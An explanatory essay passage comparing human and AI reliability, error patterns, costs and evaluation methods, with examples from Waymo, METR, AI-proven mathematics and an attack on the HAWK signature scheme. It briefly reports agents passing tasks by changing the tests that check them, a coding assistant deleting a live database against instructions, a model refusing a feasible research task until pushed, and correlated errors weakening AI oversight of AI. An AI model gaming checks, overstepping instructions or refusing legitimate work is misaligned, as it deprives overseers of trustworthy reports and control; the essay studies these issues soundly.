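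A fair change of conditions should leave the correct answer the same, and researchers shouldn't select examples because one side fails on them. Ollikka and colleagues partly broke the second rule by choosing about half of their rotated pictures because a neural network had got them wrong. They also analyzed the rotated pictures that the network had got right separately. People were still nearly perfect on these, while the best vision-only network tested scored 82%, so there was still a gap, although the choice of pictures had exaggerated it.

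The strength of the change matters too. "40% blur" and "40% noise" may be very different in difficulty, so Xu and colleagues propose measuring a distortion by how much it hurts people:

Δ = (average on distorted pictures − average on clear pictures) / spread on clear pictures

Researchers first convert each person's accuracy, p, to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that differences near 100% aren't squeezed together. Δ is the change in average log-odds divided by the standard deviation of these values. Suppose the average is 2.9 on clear pictures (about 95% correct) and 1.1 on blurred ones (75%). With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is (1.1 − 2.9) / 0.5 = −3.6. A kind of noise with the same Δ is about as hard for people as the blur, so researchers can compare how models do on each. At the extreme end of the scale, people are only guessing, so researchers can learn little about human vision from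 a comparison there.

The measure is fair to people by design, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar a picture is to a model. To judge that, researchers also need to know what was in the model's training data, which many companies keep secret.

The attack on KataGo is a different kind of change because researchers designed it to defeat one program. Finding it took roughly a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo. The experiment doesn't show that people lack similar weaknesses, because nobody can search for them by playing millions of practice games against a human champion. Some Go and chess players regard the attack as ordinary preparation, much like using a computer to look for mistakes in an opponent's past games.

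Resisting attacks and coping with ordinary variation are also separate abilities. Among the vision models that Geirhos and colleagues tested, those trained more strongly to resist deliberate tampering did worse on randomly damaged pictures. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut these models' accuracy by 50%.

How much an attack matters depends on how often someone will use it. If KataGo wins 99% of ordinary games and 3% of games against players who know the trick, and q is the share of games against such players, its overall win rate is:

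(1 − q) × 99% + q × 3%

KataGo still wins 98% of its games if one opponent in a hundred uses the ring trick, but 51% if half of them do. A company can estimate from past records how often ordinary changes happen, such as a new scanner or a closed road in front of a driverless car. The rate of attacks is harder to predict from past records because it can jump as soon as people hear that one works. A student who uses KataGo to review games can ignore the ring trick, but someone who offers a cash prize for beating KataGo has to take it into account.

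## How often does each fail, and in what ways?

On simple questions, the best AI model now makes fewer mistakes than people. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of one set correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for people. But people and models tend to fail on different kinds of question, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. Agents also sometimes pass a task by cheating, which the score alone doesn't show.

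### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how often a system completes a series of tasks without failing. If it succeeds on 90% of tasks and its failures are independent, it completes eight in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three:

nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures, which matters more as the series gets longer:

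| Success rate | Nines | 8 tasks in a row | 100 tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 43% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99% | 90% |

Failures often aren't independent, though. An agent that always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average as an agent that fails at random on 10% of all tasks. A company can safely give the first agent the nine kinds of task it succeeds on, but the second could fail on any task.

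To tell such agents apart, researchers run each task several times. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k tries succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. For an agent that succeeded in c of n tries at a task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. Suppose an agent succeeded in five of six tries. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failed try, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four tries include at least one success. Pass@k, the older measure, suits programming tasks where a test can pick out the working version, but a customer who wants a refund needs the agent to get it right the first time.

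The share of tasks an AI completes at least once can be much higher than the share it completes every time. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three tries on 87.6% of tasks, but all three times on only 58.8%. If every try at every task had the same chance of success, equal to its 73.8% average, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 40% of tasks. Some tasks were therefore reliably easy for it and others reliably hard.

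*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each agent five times on every task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Many agents coped well when a tool stopped responding but did worse when someone reworded the request. The reliability score depends partly on whether an agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants a refund.

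### Time horizons at higher success rates

METR's 50% time horizon describes tasks on which an agent fails half of the time, which few employers would accept. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because agents are more successful on shorter tasks. In the earlier example, an agent had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. That agent's curve follows a simple rule:

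odds of success = 50% horizon / task length

For a half-hour task, the odds are 2 / 0.5, or 4 to 1, which is 80%.

The best models' 50% horizon was about one work week in November 2026. If the same rule applied to a horizon of 40 hours, the longest task at each success rate would be:

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes |
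| 99.9% | 2.4 minutes |

Only the first row is based on a measurement. The curve is steeper for some models than for others, so the true 80% horizon could be well above or below 10 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so even the 40-hour figure is uncertain.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. In a set of 100 tasks, an agent with a 99% success rate fails about one, so a single faulty task would double its failure rate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates.

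### Easy questions that people and models get wrong

Models have quickly become more reliable, at least on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

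| | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| People | 90.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

If the newer Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did much better because it got a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 83.4% on the same measure, so the newer version failed less than half as often, under three months later. But these questions take one step and no tools, so they don't show that agents have improved as much on longer work.

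Twelve of the 18 models beat the human average on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, which made the test harder for AI. They then dropped questions that fewer than three in four people had solved, which made people look better.

Nobody knows how people would do on the 16-try measure, because each person answered a question only once. Repeating a question is also a poor way to test people, because they will probably remember their previous answer.

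People and models struggled with different kinds of questions. Before the difficult questions were dropped, people scored lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and highest on vision (84%). The models scored highest on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects that partly hid one another. Because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to make models fail, the order of the categories is more informative than the percentages.

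### Do people and AI err on the same cases?

Two judges can be equally accurate but fail on completely different cases. Error consistency measures how much more often they err on the same cases than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Take two judges who are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The formula compares this expected figure with the observed one:

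κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the judges match on 85% of cases and would match on 82% by chance, κ (kappa) is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap only by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) showed that, for equally accurate judges, a κ of 0.17 is what we would expect if one judge copied the other on 17% of cases and decided independently on the rest.

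Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks. Each picture in one set combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these pictures, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33, while a person and a standard network had a κ of 0.07. Two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other, even though one was modeled on the brain.

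κ is hard to measure when judges are very accurate, because there are few errors to compare. In the 90% example, only three cases in a hundred separate a κ of 0.17 from a κ of 0. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases and an accuracy of about 75%. Unequal accuracy also limits κ. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other 75%, they must disagree on at least 20% of cases, so κ can't exceed 0.27.

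Klein and colleagues added margins of error to a later comparison of people with 52 vision models. The gap between people and models was still clear, but many of the differences between models no longer were.

Research on newer kinds of model gives a more mixed picture:

- On chart-reading tests, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that models' error patterns matched people's far less well than people's matched one another's.
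- On Dutch word puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models usually did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.
- On everyday reasoning, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models missed some of the same questions.

People and models can also make similar kinds of mistakes without failing on the same questions. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's. For example, two students can both lose most of their marks to arithmetic slips, but on different problems.

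### Why copies of a model fail together

Shared errors matter most when one judge checks another. If two judges each have an error rate q, the chance that both are wrong about a case is:

q² + κ × q × (1 − q)

This table uses the 2020 values of κ and assumes that every judge is wrong 10% of the time:

| Pair of judges | κ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 1.6% |
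| Two people | 0.33 | 4.0% |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 7.4% |
| Two that always err together | 1 | 10.0% |

A second network would catch about a quarter of the first one's errors, while a person would catch more than four-fifths. These figures are specific to old networks and strange pictures, but the formula works for any pair of equally accurate judges.

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they share any mistakes left by training. They can still give different answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions a model failed all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Asking another copy helps only with the second kind. A hundred employees have had different teachers and made different mistakes in the past, so they are less likely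 to share a blind spot, although a bad instruction from their manager can still mislead them all.

Using another company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers even more often, including models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

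Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this agreement, because when the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, for people as well as AI, so 33% is probably too low a reference point.

Shared errors also make AI a biased judge of other AI. Goel and colleagues had a Qwen model grade a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model without an answer key. It marked the smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

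In hiring, AI models that judge applicants similarly could lead every firm to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the 20% is due to using AI.

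### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the largest records of AI and human failures on the same task. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and reports a wider gap for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

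If 841 is 82% of the human total, people would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, or 3.8 per million miles. Waymo had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles.

An independent study also favored Waymo, but by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety conducted the study, which covered reported crashes, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, where Waymo's advantage seems to have been smaller.

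The human crash rates are estimates, since no group of people drove the same trips. The institute's human rate for reported crashes is barely higher than the human rate for injury crashes implied by Waymo's figures. Many crashes injure nobody, so the two comparisons must have used different roads or different ways of counting. Hughes (2026) writes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

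The average driver is also a weak standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile, Waymo's advantage over them would be 64% instead of 82%. Waymo would be no safer than the average driver only if the estimate of human crashes were about 5.5 times too high. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but an error large enough to erase it is unlikely.

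Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles of human driving. A difference of one or two deaths would greatly change the result.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol cars, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and attempts to fix it after similar incidents in May. The DMV called it "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too.

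The crash rate is consistent with the ban because it is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five areas (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Suppose freeway construction zones made up 0.1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars had five times as many injury crashes there as human drivers would over the same distance. That would add only about four or five crashes to the total and reduce the 82% advantage by less than a percentage point. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't affect the crash rate.

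Waymo's cars also share their software, so when one drives into a closure, every other Waymo may do the same in the same situation, as the three cars on Route 101 suggest. It therefore makes sense to restrict the whole fleet until the company fixes the fault, whereas the state has no reason to take away other people's licenses when one person drives into a closure.

People drive into closures too, so the ban doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people in construction zones. A comparison would require counting how often each drives into closures per mile.

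### Can anyone notice the failure?

An error that someone notices in time may take only a few minutes to fix. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and fails ten. If it marks those ten as doubtful, a person can redo them and use the other 90. If it gives no warning, someone has to check all 100 to find the failures.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of those ratings. Ratings are well calibrated if they match the success rate, so that an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. They discriminate well if successful tasks get higher ratings than failed ones. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and rates every task at 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved in customer service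 but not in general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

Models from different companies also differ in how often a wrong answer comes with a warning. In the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't check how often the models hedged correct answers, so a warning may not indicate that an answer is wrong.

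The worst failures can matter more than the number of failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They score safety like this:

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity)

An agent that does the greatest possible harm in 1% of its tasks still scores 0.99 on safety, which is a reason to report safety separately instead of averaging it with the other measures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

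### Cheating that a task score hides

An agent can also pass a task by cheating, for example by changing the test meant to check its work. If nobody looks at how it passed, the cheating raises its score. To keep cheating out of its time horizons, METR uses language models and keywords to search its records of agents' runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and reviewers find that it cheated on ten of those, its corrected score is 70%. Any cheating the reviewers miss still counts as success.

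To learn whether an employee would cheat less than an agent, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and the same opportunities to cheat.

The best evidence on human cheating comes from much simpler experiments, in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 such studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019) and found that people gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A die roll takes seconds and has little in common with a long programming task, where someone might be more tempted to cut corners to meet a deadline, or more worried that a colleague will read the code.

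## How can the measures be combined, and when is one enough?

A buyer choosing between a person and an AI system has to turn several measures into one decision. The buyer can look for an option that is better on every measure, set minimum requirements, compare each option's full set of results, or convert everything into money. These methods can lead to different choices from the same figures. One measure is enough when a single success is all that matters and someone can check it, as with a mathematical proof.

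Take a company with three ways of doing a task. The numbers are invented:

| | Cost per task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $2 | 6% |
| AI with a $20 human review | $22 | 3% |
| Person | $60 | 2% |

### Ruling out what is worse on every measure

No option in the table is better than another on both cost and errors, because the cheaper of any two makes more errors. But if a supplier offered the company a second AI system that cost $5 and had a 7% error rate, the company could reject it in favor of the first, even if its managers disagreed about how much an error costs.

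Dominance settles fewer choices as the number of measures grows. If a coin toss decided which of two options was better on each of k measures, the chance that one option won every toss would be:

2 × 0.5^k

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If the measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two options dominates the other would be 50% with two measures, 6% with five and less than 1% with eight. Real measures are often related (a smaller model usually costs less and uses less energy), so dominance is more common. Dominance ignores the size of a difference. An option that costs half as much as another but has an error rate 0.1 percentage points higher doesn't dominate it, although most buyers would prefer it.

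### Setting minimum requirements

The company could instead rule out any option with an error rate above 3% and pick the cheapest of the rest, which is AI with a review. A low price then can't make up for too many errors. Safety rules often work this way. For example, someone who can't see the road doesn't get a driving license, however well they know the traffic laws.

The choice can depend on where the company sets the error limit. With a limit of 2.5%, it would have to use people and pay $60 a task instead of $22. With a limit of 6%, it would use AI alone for $2. A manager who already knows the three error rates can pick a limit that favors the option they prefer, so the company should set the limit before testing.

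Showing that a system meets a strict limit also takes a lot of testing. A system with a 3% error rate would get through 100 tasks without an error about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so even a perfect record on 100 tasks is only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3%.

### Publishing a profile without a total

A profile reports each measure separately and lets readers decide how much each one matters. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a profile for policymakers called the AI Capability Indicators, which more than 50 experts worked on over five years. It has nine scales of human ability, including language, creativity, vision and object manipulation, each with five levels. The OECD wanted to relate AI to the abilities people use at work, because benchmark results alone mean little to people outside the field. It acknowledges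 that good benchmarks for the advanced levels often don't exist yet.

The indicators handle uneven ability in two ways. The scales are separate, so a system can be high on one and low on another. Within a scale, the OECD uses each level to describe what AI systems can do "accurately and consistently", so a system that occasionally solves a very hard problem shouldn't get a high rating for it. That makes sense for an employer who needs reliable work, but it would hide a rare success that mattered a great deal.

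Readers can use the parts of a profile they need, such as language for a translation agency or manipulation for a warehouse. The OECD has since compared the nine scales with the requirements of different occupations and introduced an AI Capability Gap Index, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, produced a profile that does have a total. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from a theory of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, and each counts for 10 points:

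| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading". A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing memories would score 90%, even though it could never permanently learn anything new. They recommend reporting the score for each ability as well as the total.

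*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total because great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's result would then fall from 57% to zero, because it scored zero for storing memories. If it gained a single point there, its geometric mean would jump to 49%, while its ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. Anyone who combines the scores has to decide how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and can't work that out from the data.

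Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets this as requiring parity in every ability, so a system with uneven abilities fails however high its total score. The same results can therefore support saying both that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI and that it completely lacked one of the necessary abilities.

Requiring a system to pass on every ability can be much stricter than it sounds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and one of its example profiles is above the human median on all ten. If scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would have such a profile. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well below half. A system could fall short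 of this requirement and still have a better profile than most people.

The company in the example can't tell from a profile which option to choose, because its profile is the table it started with. The profiles of AI ability also leave out what the systems cost to run.

### Converting everything into money

If L is the average loss from an error, the full cost of a task is:

full cost = price + error rate × L

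For the three options, this gives:

- AI alone: 2 + 0.06L
- AI with a review: 22 + 0.03L
- Person: 60 + 0.02L

AI alone and AI with a review cost the same when 2 + 0.06L = 22 + 0.03L. Then 0.03L = 20, so L is about $667. AI with a review and a person cost the same when 22 + 0.03L = 60 + 0.02L. Then 0.01L = 38, so L is $3,800. AI alone is the cheapest option below $667, AI with a review is cheapest from there to $3,800, and a person is cheapest above that. This table shows the full cost per task at three values of L:

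| Loss per error | AI alone | AI with a review | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | **$8** | $25 | $62 |
| $1,000 | $62 | **$52** | $80 |
| $5,000 | $302 | $172 | **$160** |

This method always produces a decision, which can differ for each kind of task. Suppose an error costs $100 on 70% of the company's tasks, $1,000 on 25% and $5,000 on 5%. If the company uses one option for everything, AI alone is cheapest, at an average of $36.20 per task. If it uses the cheapest option for each kind of task, the average falls to $26.60. To do that, it has to know in advance which tasks are expensive to get wrong.

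Small differences in error rates can change the answer a lot. If reviewed AI errs 2.5% of the time instead of 3%, a person is the better choice only when an error costs more than $7,600, twice the earlier figure. If it errs 2% of the time, a person is never the better choice. The company would have to check nearly 2,000 tasks done by reviewed AI and as many done by a person before a gap between 2% and 3% exceeded the margin of error.

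People may also disagree about L. An insurer might set it at the cost of correcting a wrongly refused claim, while a patient who goes without treatment loses far more. Some losses, such as a wrongful arrest, have no agreed price. Economists sometimes replace money with utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. This lets a company treat a loss that would bankrupt it as far worse than ten losses a tenth of the size.

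### When errors come in clusters

If every error does the same harm, the average harm doesn't depend on whether errors are scattered or happen together. But each error can do more harm when many happen at once, and copies of an AI system tend to fail together.

Suppose the company does 1,000 tasks a month and an error costs $500. AI alone is the cheapest option, at $32 per task. Its 6% error rate could mean about 60 errors every month, or none in nine months out of ten and 600 in the tenth, after a faulty software update. Either way, errors cost the company an average of $30,000 a month.

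Now suppose that customers start to leave after 100 errors in a month, so that each further error costs $2,000. The bad month costs:

100 × $500 + 500 × $2,000 = $1,050,000

Averaged over ten months, that is $105 per task. If a reviewer still catches half of the errors and a person's errors stay scattered, the full costs per task are:

| | Scattered AI errors | Clustered AI errors |
|---|---|---|
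| AI alone | **$32** | $107 |
| AI with a review | $37 | **$67** |
| Person | $70 | $70 |

AI alone goes from the cheapest option to the most expensive, although its error rate hasn't changed.

Clusters can also make AI cheaper, because a batch of errors is easier to notice. Suppose the company checks each day's 50 tasks. On the first day of the bad month, it finds about 30 errors, stops the AI and gives the month's remaining 950 tasks to people. Its average cost over the ten months is then about $10 per task, plus the cost of the daily check. That is less than a third of what AI alone costs with scattered errors, which the company might never notice by checking one day's work.

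### When a single success is enough

Every task matters to the company, but a mathematician with an open problem needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

The mathematician also has to recognize the correct proofs. Those 500 attempts would produce about five. A checker that wrongly accepted 1% of the failures would also accept about five bad proofs, so about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, nearly eliminates this problem. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

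On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both checked in Lean. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any such power.

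Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls the result the most important in the field so far this year. Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), says the Lean check gives more certainty than a journal normally requires. That check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether VP equals VNP. Anthropic's proof is more useful than OpenAI's for judging how hard the permanent is to calculate, because it establishes a higher minimum number of steps.

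A low success rate can therefore be impressive in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 major open problems, or 9% of the about 4,000 its model had tried. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow mentions the low success rate but suggests that, if the proofs hold up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. In contrast, a translator who got 9% of letters right would be useless, because each customer needs their own letter.

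More than half of the results came without a Lean proof, which makes them harder to check. Leech and colleagues report that within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

Anyone who has to pay for the next attempt still needs to know the cost and the success rate. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as each success, the cost per result, including failures, was about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $10,800. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for finding an earlier set of solutions, but as Willison (2026) points out, OpenAI did not report what it spent on the problems it failed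 to solve.

Other proofs have been far more expensive. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars. The prize for solving that problem is $1 million. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so its correctness can be judged separately from whether it was worth the money.

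One measure is also not enough if mathematicians want to understand the answer. The October results included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs a day after their release. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Comparing how well AI and human mathematicians explain their proofs would require measuring how well readers understand them.

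### The attack on HAWK

One success can also be enough to refute a claim of security. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

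The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but they give much less protection than the designers had thought. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

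The attack on HAWK can be checked by running it, so nobody needs to know how often the model would find such an attack. The result doesn't show that AI is cheaper or more reliable than human cryptographers, since nobody has added up what human reviewers spent on HAWK or counted the other methods the model failed to break.

Anthropic's other main result was harder to check, so the time the model took leaves out much of the work. In about a week, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack is far too large to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Two researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to become confident that it was correct. If they spent 300 hours at $150 an hour, checking would have added $45,000 to the roughly $100,000 that the model cost.

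### Why tests for dangerous abilities often ignore the price

An attacker can also try many times and needs only one success. Suppose a model's attempts to break into a computer system succeed 2% of the time, that attempts are independent, and that failures go unnoticed. Someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting in. A 2% success rate would rule the model out for most jobs, but a rate that low offers little protection against repeated attacks.

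Testers who want to know whether a model could cause serious harm often give it a generous budget, many attempts and a good harness, and check whether it ever succeeds. They would rather overestimate a danger than miss it, and an ability that is too expensive to use today may be cheap next year. A system also doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI that could engineer a pandemic separately from AGI, and such a system could arrive before AGI does.

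Reliability matters again when failure has consequences for the attacker. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed experiment with a pathogen takes time and materials and may infect the person doing it. An attacker with a 5% chance of being caught on each attempt has only a 0.6% chance of making 100 attempts without being caught.

The price matters because it determines who can use a dangerous ability and how often. A government or a large criminal group could afford a $100,000 attack, but most individuals couldn't. If the price fell to a thirtieth of its previous level each year, as CatalystNeuro estimates for AI abilities in general, the same attack would cost about $3,300 after one year and $110 after two. When a single success could cause the harm, as with a pandemic, the number of people who can afford to try matters most. For fraud, a lower price also means more victims,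 since after one year a criminal with $100,000 could pay for 30 attacks instead of one.

Testers should also report how much they spent when they find nothing, because a model that fails with $1,000 might succeed with $100,000. Their instructions to the model can also affect the result. In Anthropic's AES project, Claude at first refused to look for a better attack because it considered the task impossible, and it succeeded only after the researcher repeatedly told it to aim for something new. Testers who stopped at the first refusal would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

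## Where have single-number comparisons misled forecasters and policymakers?

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Ten years later the United States has more radiologists but still too few. Hinton had judged a whole job by one measure, accuracy at reading images. Others have read too much into GPT-4's bar exam percentile and METR's time horizons. Single numbers have also led people to expect too little of AI.

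### The forecast about radiologists

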